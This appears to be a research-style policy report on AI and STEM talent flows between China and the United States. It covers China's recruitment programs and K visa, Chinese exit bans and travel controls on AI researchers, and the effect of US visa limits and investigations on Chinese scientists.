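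Few people in China noticed the country's new talent visa until Indian media compared it with the American H-1B, and then many were furious, according to Marketplace's *“China’s H-1B” talent visa gets praise abroad and backlash at home* (2025). Youth unemployment had reached almost 19% that August, and critics asked why the government was inviting foreign graduates when Chinese graduates could not find work. RADII's *China Launches New Visa to Attract STEM Talent as US Raises Barriers* also reports fear of foreign competition.

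The critics had a point about the K visa's design. Unemployed Chinese graduates would have little reason to worry about a visa for leading AI researchers, but the K visa is for "young" professionals, and the published terms did not specify how accomplished they had to be. The government now has a domestic reason to apply it cautiously, as American presidents do with the H-1B.

### Who accepted, and what happened to them

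The best evidence on whether recruitment works concerns the youth branch of Thousand Talents. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang compared 399 scientists in its first four cohorts who accepted an offer with 73 who declined. The Stanford Center on China’s Economy and Institutions' *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program* summarizes how the two groups looked beforehand:

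| Before any move to China | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Had a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year (2010 dollars) | $4,439 | $30,365 |
| Rank among similar US-based scientists with Chinese surnames | Top 15% | Top 10% |

The biggest difference between the researchers who accepted China's offers and those who declined was in the jobs they held, not the papers they had published. Nearly everyone who declined already had a faculty post abroad, while most of those who accepted were working in someone else's laboratory. China offered them independence they did not yet have, but it had much less to offer established professors.

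Shi and his colleagues compared the returnees with scientists who had similar education and early careers but stayed in universities abroad. After returning, the returnees published 27% more papers than the comparison group, and 2.4 times as many as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory. The last-author ratio fell to 1.4 when the researchers accounted for funding and team size, so those two factors explain around two-thirds of that gap.

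The program provides money and staff, so that adjustment does not make it look less effective. The last-author figure of 2.4 partly reflects a promotion, because a postdoc who gets her own laboratory in any country begins to appear last on papers. The matching also cannot rule out that the returnees were more ambitious than the scientists who stayed, or that they accepted because they knew good facilities were waiting.

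Another evaluation, *Bootstrapping Science?* (Ash, Cai and colleagues, 2022), also compared participants with matched scientists but estimated no net effect on the participants' own productivity over six years. Their output dropped at first, perhaps because moving a laboratory takes time, and then fully recovered. The two studies may disagree because they matched people or counted papers differently. China still gained several thousand trained scientists, which may matter more to it than whether they published more than they would have if they had stayed abroad.

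I would be a mistake to apply the 27% to AI.

The returnees' advantage was clearest in chemistry and the life sciences, where scientists can do very little without equipment and assistants. It may not hold for AI researchers today, because they need expensive chips, which the United States has more of, and because the scientists in the study moved more than a decade ago.

A Stanford study of 1.2 million scholars found that the number of ethnically Chinese scientists moving from overseas institutions to Chinese ones rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists leading growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). Chinese research budgets and technology companies also grew rapidly over this period, so nobody knows how much of the increase the talent programs caused.

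### AI researchers and private money

Several of the best-known AI researchers who returned to China went to companies, including Yao Shunyu at Tencent, Yang Zhilin at Moonshot, and Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher who joined ByteDance in 2025 to lead AI research. Universities have recruited others, such as Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, for Peking University in 2020. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes Ling Haibin, a computer vision researcher who helped create an early plant-identification app and is now at Westlake University in Hangzhou. Most of the ten work outside AI, and a list of people who left doesn't show how many others turned down similar offers.

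KrASIA reported that ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou, a short-video company, all openly sought returnees at the NeurIPS conference. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told the site that about 30% of the AI researchers around him went back to China. His figure is only an impression, but it fits Matt Sheehan's view that researchers no longer have to come to the United States to do the best work. This may be especially true for founders. CNA's *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) argues that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see better opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley.

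Researchers who return to China seldom do so for a higher salary. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that Silicon Valley pay packages are often two or three times those at big Chinese technology companies, though the gap is narrowing. Some star researchers are exceptions. Chinese media put Yao's package at more than 100 million yuan, which Tencent denied.

A government bonus makes up for only part of the difference in pay. An engineer who earns $600,000 a year in California and could earn $200,000 to $300,000 in Hangzhou would give up $300,000 to $400,000 a year by moving. A Qiming bonus of $420,000 to $700,000 would cover that loss for between one year and a little over two, before taxes and living costs. The bonus is unlikely to be decisive for someone planning a whole career, but the chance to lead a team, aging parents, or shares in a company that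 is about to grow might be.

No public account of these moves shows whether a talent program also paid. Qiming keeps its list secret and companies rarely disclose contracts, so it is impossible to tell how much the state and private employers each did to bring AI researchers back.

### Why few foreigners come

China's programs have mainly attracted Chinese researchers. In the Carnegie count, hardly any of the leading AI researchers working in China came from other countries. Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* reports that very few non-Chinese scientists used the youth branch of Thousand Talents. This was partly intentional. The National Academies report says the programs have always focused on Chinese citizens and the diaspora, and that embassy staff were expected to find out which Chinese-born scientists were "inclined to return."

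Lower pay deters foreigners as much as it deters returnees, and foreigners also face a language barrier and usually have no family in China. Lee mentions bureaucratic and political constraints on Chinese universities, and says some returnees lose their international collaborators. Sources told Reuters that overseas Chinese scientists, especially those with foreign citizenship or residence, feared that joining a recruitment program would bring American investigations or prevent them from getting jobs abroad later. Some instead took posts at Chinese chip companies' foreign offices, which one source described as safer.

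It is too early to conclude that the K visa has failed, because researchers submitted their papers for the 2025 conference in May 2025, months before the visa existed. IANS similarly notes that many of the researchers in the sample had chosen where to work before the recent American restrictions.

### Technology transfer or ordinary recruitment?

American security agencies see the programs as a way to transfer technology to China. Dean Boyd, a spokesman for the US counterintelligence center, told Reuters that hiring Western experts is "often just as good as acquiring the technology itself." The Pentagon's *FY23 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* (2024) names Thousand Talents, several other Chinese programs and one Russian program as threats to national security. It does not name Qiming, but it covers any program that meets the legal definition of malign. According to the National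 Academies, the Pentagon has stopped updating the names because China changes them so often.

The Chinese government says that Thousand Talents was meant to build an innovative economy and help skilled people move, and that the program respected intellectual property. Officials dismiss the accusations of theft as political and describe such recruitment as normal international practice.

Beijing is largely right that other governments recruit researchers with similar money and aims. Canada launched its Excellence Research Chairs in the same year as Thousand Talents, offering up to C$10 million over seven years for each chair, far more than the standard Chinese grant. In late 2025 it announced another C$1.7 billion to attract more than 1,000 researchers, including Canadians living abroad. The European Union set aside €500 million for 2025 to 2027 under the slogan "Choose Europe for Science,"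 and Britain created a £54 million fund to bring in a few dozen researchers and their teams. All three hoped to benefit from the turmoil in American science.

Other countries also run comparable part-time schemes, including India, Brazil and Australia, according to slides by Ash and colleagues for a later version of their study. India's scheme pays overseas scientists to visit for one to three months a year. They receive $15,000 for the first month, more than three times the monthly rate for a part-timer in Thousand Talents.

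Britain has offered a visa similar to the K visa since 2022. It lets recent graduates of leading foreign universities move there without a job offer. The British government publishes the list of universities, so applicants can check whether they qualify, whereas the K visa's announcement did not give enough detail for applicants to do so.

The American case against Chinese recruitment programs is stronger on secrecy. Canada and the European Union announce who wins their grants, and a Canadian university has no obvious reason to ask a new professor to hide the job from her American employer. Some Chinese contracts did include that request, and the Qiming program still conceals its recruits' identities. China's defense industry is another concern for American officials, although CSET found that only about 8% of youth awardees received offers from institutions closely tied to it. Most went to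 leading civilian universities.

But Boyd's remark applies to any successful recruitment. If hiring an expert is as good as acquiring the technology, Google acquires technology whenever it hires someone from Tsinghua, and so does Canada when it recruits someone from Stanford for a research chair. American officials accept that China may lawfully recruit people in the United States. Their objection is strongest when a researcher hides her Chinese job or takes files, and much weaker when she resigns, returns her laptop and moves to Hangzhou with what she has learned.

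## How does China restrict its own AI researchers from leaving?

A researcher who moves to Hangzhou may later need official permission to travel abroad. China has long controlled foreign travel by officials, executives of state-owned companies and scientists in sensitive fields. Similar controls have spread to private AI companies since 2025, according to press reports, mostly without public announcement. In summer 2026 the government also published two regulations, one covering companies that send technical staff abroad and one covering people who break technology trade rules.

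### Held passports and exit bans

State-owned companies keep the passports of their senior executives, according to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), which reproduces a Bloomberg News report. Beijing has also restricted travel by nuclear scientists and prominent university researchers for years. The state secrets law requires people who handle state secrets to get approval to travel, and their travel can stay restricted for a time after they leave the job. Western governments also monitor travel by people with security clearances, so this part of the system is not very unusual.

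An employer's refusal to approve a trip is legally different from an exit ban. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain that an official who travels without her employer's approval, or keeps a passport she should have handed in, generally faces only internal discipline. Border officers will stop her only if a competent authority has formally barred her from leaving and told the immigration service. Her employer's approval does not protect her from such a ban.

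China bases formal exit bans on Article 12 of its Exit and Entry Administration Law, which took effect in 2013. The article bars criminal suspects and people in some unresolved civil cases, among others, from leaving. Its fifth clause also bars anyone who a central government department believes may endanger national security or interests, which is broad enough to include an AI engineer who has done nothing wrong.

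Song and Guan note that the rules for public officials cover managers of state-owned companies and people who perform public duties. An engineer at a private company such as DeepSeek would not normally be either.

### DeepSeek's passports

Reports of controls on staff at private AI companies began in March 2025, about six weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model. The Wall Street Journal reported on March 1 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but had not forbidden it. Later that month, NDTV relayed a report by The Information that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key employees, especially those in research and development.

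Some later accounts give the wrong year for the DeepSeek episode. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, from May 2026, places it "earlier this year." But The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* describes both reports as news from the weeks after R1's release in January 2025. Bloomberg's May 2026 article also dates the travel advice to 2025.

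It is unclear whether the Chinese government or High-Flyer decided to collect the passports of DeepSeek employees. The Asia Business Daily attributes the decision to the government in one sentence and to High-Flyer in another. The Decoder reported that nobody had confirmed which it was, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees had given up their passports. China's Passport Law forbids anyone to withhold a passport unlawfully, so a private company would have a weak legal basis for doing so without its employees' consent or an official order. Employees who wanted to keep their jobs might still hesitate to object.

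### The founders of Manus

Manus, an AI agent company founded in Beijing, announced in July 2025 that it had moved to Singapore. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion and said Manus would close its Chinese operations. Chinese authorities quickly announced a review, noting that the company still relied on Chinese talent and technology, according to Fortune (2026).

In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both men were founders of the company and were living in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The Financial Times, which broke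 the story, cited three people with knowledge of the matter. The two men could still travel within China, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal*, and Meta maintained that its purchase of Manus was legal.

OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that on April 27 the NDRC prohibited Manus's sale to Meta in a one-line public statement that did not mention Meta. The NDRC ordered everyone involved to withdraw and gave no reasons.

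Fortune notes that Beijing routinely stops people from leaving while it investigates them, so the Manus case does not by itself prove that China was treating the founders as strategic assets. A bank executive under investigation might have been stopped too. But Xiao and Ji had already moved abroad, and they became unable to leave China because they attended a meeting there. Other founders in Singapore or California who remain Chinese citizens could reasonably become more cautious about attending such meetings.

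### Approval for staff at private companies

On May 26, 2026, Bloomberg reported that China was now requiring selected startup founders, researchers and executives working in AI at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before traveling abroad. Some private-sector engineers already had to report their travel plans, but did not necessarily need permission. Officials were selecting people by their perceived importance to the country, not simply by seniority or employer.

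Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and did not know how many people the controls covered. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. Reuters said in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report. The many later articles mostly repeat Bloomberg's account, so they add little confirmation.

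Some other outlets added details that Bloomberg did not report. The Next Web wrote that researchers at these companies were handing over their passports and that the number of people affected was growing toward several thousand. Bloomberg's article mentions passports only in connection with state-owned companies and gives no total.

Four months later, Bloomberg reported that the controls had been extended to some families. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) says they affect the spouses and children of people whose work officials consider paramount to state security. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk, summarizing the same report, said some executives' relatives need approval even for a short trip. It was unclear whether the restrictions applied to every listed person's family, and officials reportedly planned to add more people to the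 list over time.

### Sending technical staff abroad

The State Council's outbound investment rules, Order No. 837, took effect on July 1, 2026. They are the first State Council-level rules to cover Chinese investment abroad comprehensively, according to Charltons' *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026). Most of the order concerns approvals and security reviews, but Article 13 restricts how companies use their people.

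China bans the export of some technologies and requires a license for others. According to Han Kun (2026), Article 13 bars investors from getting around these controls by sending technicians abroad, arranging for staff to work there, giving technical guidance across the border or organizing training. Some investors had previously treated these methods as a legal gray area, according to the international law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

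If an AI company in Hangzhou opened a subsidiary in Singapore and sent five engineers to rebuild its recommendation system there, it might well need an export license, even if they took no files. China has restricted exports of some recommendation technology since 2020, and the engineers would be transferring the technology by doing the work. Unlike the American deemed export rule, Article 13 does not depend on the recipient's nationality.

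If one of the engineers resigned and found her own job in Singapore, Article 13 would not clearly apply, because she would not be making or carrying out an investment. She could still break China's technology export rules by passing on restricted technology. Article 13 is therefore better suited to stopping companies from relocating whole teams, as Manus did, than to stopping individuals from leaving. The law firm Haynes Boone, in *China's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation*, does not think the order automatically reopens investments completed before July.

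### The exit rules of September 2026

Under Article 4 of China's new exit and entry rules, Order No. 841, the commerce ministry and other central departments can bar citizens from leaving if they have broken export control, technology trade or other regulations in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security (Chinese text and translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). The departments do not have to show that any harm occurred. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times (2026) interprets "may endanger" to mean that authorities will act before harm is done.

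Exit bans on people who commit offenses abroad that endanger national security last from six months to three years. The technology clause sets no limit, so a ban under it could in principle last indefinitely.

Article 6 requires the department to inform the person in writing of the facts, reasons and legal basis for the decision and the ways to challenge it, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Officials could easily apply that exception to many AI cases, and an engineer might then learn of her exit ban only at the airport.

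The technology clause is narrower than AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) suggests when it calls the restrictions "sweeping." Song and Guan stress that the clause requires a violation, and that officials may not bar someone solely because of her occupation or employer. On their reading, Order No. 841 does not create a general system of exit approval either. The order therefore cannot easily explain the controls at Alibaba, which began months earlier and apply to people who have not been accused of anything. Officials could be relying on the older national security clause, secrecy law or simply pressure that employers do not want to resist. Bloomberg did not identify a legal basis.

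The new rules may still make companies stricter. Song and Guan advise companies to include foreign travel in their export control checks and to look closely at employees who plan to join overseas competitors, and they list AI among the fields that need particular care. A cautious company might refuse a trip that the law would allow, especially if it cannot tell whether answering technical questions at a conference counts as an export.

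The controls differ greatly in how well outsiders can confirm them:

| Measure | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against visiting the United States | March 2025 | Press report |
| Passports held at DeepSeek | March 2025 | Press report; unclear who ordered it |
| Manus founders barred from leaving | March 2026 | Three unnamed sources |
| Sale of Manus prohibited | April 2026 | Official statement |
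| Travel approval for selected private AI staff | May 2026 | Unnamed sources; no official comment |
| Limits on sending technical staff abroad | July 2026 | Published regulation |
| Exit bans for technology violations | September 2026 | Published regulation |
| Travel approval for some relatives | September 2026 | Unnamed sources |

### Why Beijing wants these controls

According to press reports, China restricts researchers' travel because officials fear that they will reveal sensitive information abroad, that foreign companies will hire them or buy their technology, and that a foreign government might detain an executive to gain leverage over China. The precedent for the last fear is the case of Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer. Canadian police arrested her in December 2018 at the request of the United States, and she could not go home for almost three years.

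Fear of detention explains the advice against visiting America, but it is a poor reason to require approval for every foreign trip, including holidays in countries that would never arrest a Chinese engineer at America's request. Concern about leaks better explains this rule, because an engineer could reveal secrets in any country. That concern would extend to engineers' children, who also need permission to travel, only if officials worry that someone will use the children to put pressure on their parents.

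Controls on relatives are probably meant to keep people from emigrating, since an engineer whose family must stay in China is likely to come back from a conference. This is an inference from how the controls work, and no official has given it as the reason. Bloomberg's sources described preventing leaks as a key goal and did not necessarily connect the May restrictions with Manus.

### What the controls could cost China

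Researchers who cannot attend meetings abroad miss some of the tacit knowledge their employers want. Young engineers may also leave sooner. Bloomberg suggested that those with global ambitions might have to choose between staying in China and going abroad early in their careers, presumably before officials consider them important enough to list. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* warns that the restrictions could have the opposite effect from the one Beijing wants.

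The controls may also deter Chinese researchers abroad from returning, because they could lose the freedom to leave again (Australian Institute of International Affairs, *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*). Damien Ma, who worked on the Carnegie count of conference authors, told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*).

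The net effect on China depends on how many researchers the controls keep in the country and how many they deter from returning. Suppose officials apply the controls to 1,000 engineers, 3% of whom would otherwise take jobs abroad each year. Perfect controls would keep 30 people a year. If 600 Chinese researchers normally return each year, deterring 5% of them would cancel that gain.

These numbers are invented, and they don't account for how good the researchers are. The 30 people kept at home would be among China's best, which favors the controls. But the potential returnees with the most to fear would also be very good, since officials have little reason to list an ordinary engineer. Beijing would also see the benefit much more easily than the harm, because it knows whose travel requests it has refused but has no record of a researcher in California who quietly decides against a job in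 Beijing.

So far, the harms from these controls are only predictions. Ma's latest count predates the approval requirement that Bloomberg reported. Later counts could show whether fewer researchers return, although changes in pay and American visa policy would also affect them. Conference attendance might provide earlier evidence. If Chinese companies kept publishing papers but their senior authors stopped presenting them in person, the controls would be a plausible cause, especially at a conference in Singapore or Europe, where American visa refusals could not explain the absences.

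## Do visa limits and investigations drive researchers away?

American visa limits and investigations have probably driven some Chinese students and scientists away, though fewer than the most widely quoted figures. The evidence is strongest for students who chose another country for their doctorates and weaker for established scientists who left. Very little of the evidence is specifically about AI.

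### How many scientists left

The best-known numbers come from Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*. They searched a huge database of scientific papers for authors with common Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later only from foreign ones. Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the study, gives the total as 19,955 people between 2010 and 2021. In 2010, 900 left, and 48% of them went to mainland China or Hong Kong. In 2021, 2,621 left, and 67% went there. In people, that is:

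| Destination | 2010 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| China | about 430 | about 1,760 |
| Other countries | about 470 | about 860 |
| Total | 900 | 2,621 |

A surname does not show where someone was born, so the summary's term "China-born" may not fit all the scientists it describes. The count would include a professor named Wong who was born in Ohio and moved to Toronto, but miss a scientist from Wuhan who took the surname Miller after marrying. The table also shows numbers of people, not rates. The number of scientists with Chinese surnames working in the United States grew over the same years, so some increase in departures was likely anyway.

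Many articles repeat that departures rose by 75% after the China Initiative began in 2018. Chemistry World quotes the original wording, that the departure rate was 75% higher "in the last three years," but the quotation doesn't give the years used for comparison. The figure probably compares the average for 2019 to 2021 with the average for 2010 to 2018. Given the total of 19,955 departures, that would mean about 1,400 a year in the earlier period and 2,450 a year in the later one.

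The 75% figure is very weak evidence that the China Initiative drove people out, because steady growth would produce almost the same result. If departures had risen by 10.2% every year, from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, the average for the last three years would be 74% above the average for the first nine, with no change in the trend in 2018.

A more useful question is whether departures sped up. A draft of the study by Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) gives yearly counts of moves to China, which are somewhat lower than those in the published version: 370 in 2010, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. The annual growth rate fell slightly, from 14% before 2018 to 12% after, but the annual increase rose from about 87 people to about 143.

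The estimate of extra departures depends on which of these trends would have continued. If moves to China had kept rising by 87 a year, there would have been about 1,320 in 2021, 170 fewer than the actual number. If they had kept rising by 14% a year, there would have been about 1,580, more than the actual number. The China Initiative may therefore have added a couple of hundred moves that year, or none.

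The departure dates are also imprecise. According to the notes to Xie and colleagues' data, a scientist's year of departure is the year of her first paper after she stopped using an American address. Someone who moved in 2017 and took two years to publish again would count as leaving in 2019, after the initiative began.

### What scientists said in surveys

Xie and his colleagues also analyzed a survey of 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States and 61% had thought about leaving. Among those who had ever held a federal grant, 45% wanted to avoid applying for another. Most of them (84%) said they feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, which is understandable because professors had been prosecuted over grant forms.

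The 72% combines 51% who felt unsafe with 21% who were unsure. When the survey asked why people felt unsafe, 67% chose government investigations and almost as many, 65%, chose anti-Asian violence, which had risen during the pandemic.

The sample has serious weaknesses. The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest, sent out the survey through its members and 11 professional associations, and the response rate is unknown. Xie and colleagues warn that people who felt affected by the China Initiative were more likely to respond, and that respondents knew what the survey was for. Both problems would exaggerate the harm. Only 30% of respondents were 40 or younger, compared with 63% of similar scientists in a large government survey.

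A smaller survey at five universities, run from the University of Michigan, had a known response rate of 32%. Of its respondents, 59% felt unsafe, but only 32% had thought about moving to Asia, compared with nearly half in the larger survey. Fear among these scientists therefore seems widespread, but the larger survey's estimate that 61% had considered leaving may be too high.

Neither survey included scientists of other backgrounds, but *Racial Profiling Among Scientists* (2021), by the Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans, compared 658 scientists of Chinese descent with 782 others. About 51% of those of Chinese descent reported considerable fear of government surveillance, against 12% of the others, according to *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024). The response rate was under 7%, but differences in who chose to answer are unlikely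 to explain all of such a wide gap.

Many people who think about leaving a country never do. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 leading Chinese-origin AI researchers, and 87 were still at American institutions six years later.

### The students who went elsewhere

Flynn and colleagues have better evidence because they compared ethnically Chinese students with other students. They used the online CVs of about 129,000 people around the world who started doctorates in science, engineering or medicine between 2008 and 2019, and inferred ethnicity from names. They treated 2016, when relations between the two countries began to worsen, as the turning point.

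The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much two groups changed. Suppose the share of ethnically Chinese students who chose American universities fell from 30% to 25%, while the share among everyone else fell from 24% to 22.5%. The first share fell by 5 points and the second by 1.5. Something that affected all students, such as higher tuition, could explain a fall of 1.5 points in both groups. Something specific to ethnically Chinese students must explain the remaining 3.5 points. The method works only if the two shares would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they did before 2016.

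The shares in that example are invented, but Flynn and his colleagues did find a gap of 3.5 percentage points. They describe it as a 15% decline because 24% of all the students in their data enrolled in the United States. For ethnically Chinese students from the top tenth of universities, the gap was 5.7 points. These students became more likely to enroll in other English-speaking countries, such as Britain, rather than stay in China.

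Ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities became 3.6 percentage points less likely to take their first job in the United States. That is a decline of about 4% relative to the 85% of all graduates in the data who stayed.

The United States loses more researchers from the decline in enrollment than from the decline in the share of graduates who stay. Suppose 1,000 Chinese students would normally start American doctorates and 850 of them would stay to work. If 15% fewer come, the country loses about 128 of those 850. If the rest are also 4% less likely to stay, it loses about 29 more. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society similarly told Times Higher Education that the loss of incoming students "may ultimately be larger than the departures" of established scientists.

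### Why the researchers suspect a chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when fear of a measure changes the behavior of people it does not directly affect. Flynn and his colleagues give several reasons for thinking that perceived hostility explains their results better than formal rules do.

Enrollment began to fall in 2016, but the government did not shorten visas for some Chinese graduate students or start the China Initiative until 2018. This timing counts against the formal rules as the original cause. It also weakens the explanation that hostility drove students away. Students who started in autumn 2016 had mostly applied by the previous winter and accepted offers by April, before Donald Trump had secured the Republican nomination, so his campaign can hardly have deterred many of them. The first part of the decline either had some other cause or was partly chance.

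The decline also extended to people whom the government had little reason to target. Ethnically Chinese students who had never studied in China became less likely to enroll. Among scientists already in the United States, output fell by about as much for those without professional ties to China as for those with them. There was a smaller decline among researchers with Chinese surnames and non-Chinese first names, many of whom were probably born in America. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, because better jobs in China would not obviously attract someone with no connection to the country.

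Politics seems to matter too. Enrollment fell at universities in Republican-leaning states but not in Democratic-leaning ones. Applications from Chinese citizens dropped by about a third at a university in a Republican-leaning state, with no such drop at one in a Democratic-leaning state. Admissions committees and consular officers cannot have caused this drop. But only these two universities supplied suitable records, and Chinese students may have been following jobs, since many of the best technology jobs are in California, Washington and Massachusetts, which all lean Democratic.

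Visa refusals do not explain this finding, since other researchers found no sudden rise in refusals of Chinese students in 2016. Flynn and his colleagues also found that American teams with ethnically Chinese members became less likely to cite papers from China, while American teams as a whole cited them as often as before. Scientists who wanted to avoid suspicion might well behave this way.

Given these findings, fear is a good explanation for part of the decline. They do not show how much of the decline any one visa rule or investigation caused, because the study treats rhetoric, public opinion and policy together. If perceived hostility was the main cause, repealing a single visa rule might not bring many students back.

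### Scientists who stayed

Flynn and his colleagues also matched about 45,000 ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States with others who had similar careers before 2013. After 2016 the Chinese group published about 8% fewer papers than the comparison group, and about 11% fewer in American journals. They were also 10% more likely to stop publishing. Lim (2024) reported in *Washington’s scrutiny of Chinese and Chinese American scientists is hurting their productivity* that the fall in output was at most 6% in the first version of the study, so the size of the estimate depends somewhat on the method.

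Papers could have fallen for reasons other than fear. Professors who relied on Chinese doctoral students would have had fewer people to run their experiments. Others may have moved to companies that publish less. Field is not among the characteristics the researchers list for matching, so if ethnically Chinese scientists were more concentrated in fields with many industry jobs, the measured fall could reflect better job offers rather than discouragement.

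*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of US-based scientists: 6,926 who had written at least three papers with colleagues in China, and 13,685 who had collaborated only with other countries. After 2018, the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year. By the end of 2021, 92% of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95% of the second. The lost funding may reflect both rejected applications and grants that scientists were too nervous to apply for.

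Many scientists with Chinese collaborators moved to new topics. Gang Chen, for instance, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Scientists who switched generally lost less funding than those who did not, but changing topics did not protect scientists of Asian descent, younger scientists or those in the most sensitive fields.

Medical researchers reacted similarly to the health agency's inquiries. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) found that scientists who had collaborated with China published less in the life sciences after the inquiries. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Officials worried about leaks may see that reluctance as a success, but research suffers when scientists abandon harmless projects, and frightened scientists are unlikely to distinguish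 carefully between harmless projects and risky ones.

### Jobs that move abroad

A company that cannot get a visa for someone may hire abroad instead. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Glennon (2024) studied American multinationals after the annual cap on H-1B visas fell sharply in 2004. Companies that depended on these visas expanded their foreign offices. According to an earlier version of the paper quoted by Reason, the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad for every visa rejection, and the most globalized hired 0.9.

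If the government rejected ten applicants from one of those highly globalized companies, the company would therefore hire about nine people abroad. This weakens the argument that visa limits create jobs for Americans, but China does not necessarily gain. A machine learning engineer who ends up in Google's London office still works for an American company, and her tacit knowledge stays with her employer. The United States mainly loses her taxes and the chance that she will start a company in the country. Glennon's data are also about 20 years old and cover every kind of H-1B job.

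Evidence on the $100,000 H-1B fee so far comes mostly from models. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery* (2026) estimates that employers would pay the fee for only 30% to 56% of the candidates subject to it. Candidates subject to the fee make up about 60% of the lottery pool, so the pool would shrink by 26% to 42%. Chinese doctoral students in the United States, who are exempt from the fee, would then face fewer competitors. The fee could thus help American AI companies keep researchers who trained in the United States, but discourage the companies from recruiting in Zurich or Beijing.

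Cato Institute's *Trump’s Other Tariff* cites a Bloomberg report that recruiters for large technology companies were favoring graduates and other immigrants already in the country. Cato opposes the visa fee, but the fee clearly gives employers a reason to prefer these candidates.

Borjas (2026), in *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand*, is more favorable to the fee. He estimates that H-1B workers earn 15% less than comparable Americans, that many employers would therefore still profit from hiring them after paying about $100,000, and that a fee would make the H-1B workforce more skilled. Bloomberg Government's *Research Backing $100,000 H-1B Fee Under Fire Ahead of Hearing* (2026) reports that critics say errors in the paper distorted its estimate of the wage gap, and that Borjas had recently advised the White House. Even an accurate average across all H-1B workers would be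 a poor guide to what employers would pay for leading AI researchers.

It will take several years of career data to see how the visa measures of 2025 and 2026 have affected AI researchers.

### Push or pull?

Push factors, such as investigations, make scientists want to leave the United States, while pull factors, such as a well-equipped laboratory in Shanghai, attract them elsewhere. The US government needs to know which matters more, because it can stop an unfair investigation but can do little about Chinese laboratories.

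China's pull was clearly important before the China Initiative. More than 4,500 Chinese researchers left the United States for China in 2017, about twice as many as in 2010, according to a study reported in Physics World. In the data from Xie and his colleagues, annual moves to China quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, while moves to other countries rose by about 85%. China accounted for about three-quarters of the total increase. A general push out of America should have raised departures to every destination, so the much larger rise in moves to China points toward pull. The evidence isn't conclusive, because scientists who feel unwelcome in America may choose the country where they have family.

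The students in Flynn's data, by contrast, chose other English-speaking countries over the United States. Enrollment in China did not rise, so Chinese pay and laboratories are a poor explanation for their choice. The number of Indian students enrolling in the United States did not rise either, so it is unlikely that Indian students had taken their places.

The pandemic cannot explain Flynn's results, because his data end in 2019. It could distort the departure counts for 2020 and 2021 in either direction. Closed borders and quarantines made moving harder, while anti-Asian violence and long separation from parents gave people reasons to go. Almost all the moves to China in excess of a straight-line projection from 2010 to 2018 occurred in 2021, when the pandemic and the China Initiative were both under way, so their effects cannot be separated using these counts.

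American funding cuts are a newer reason for researchers to leave. Yisu Zhou, a professor at Duke Kunshan University, told Times Higher Education that President Trump's science policy in his second term had accelerated departures. The cuts are too recent to have affected any of the career data above. They also hurt scientists of every nationality, so researchers could use Flynn's method to estimate their effect. If Chinese and German scientists left at similar rates after losing grants, the cause would probably be money, but a much higher rate among Chinese scientists would make suspicion a likelier explanation.

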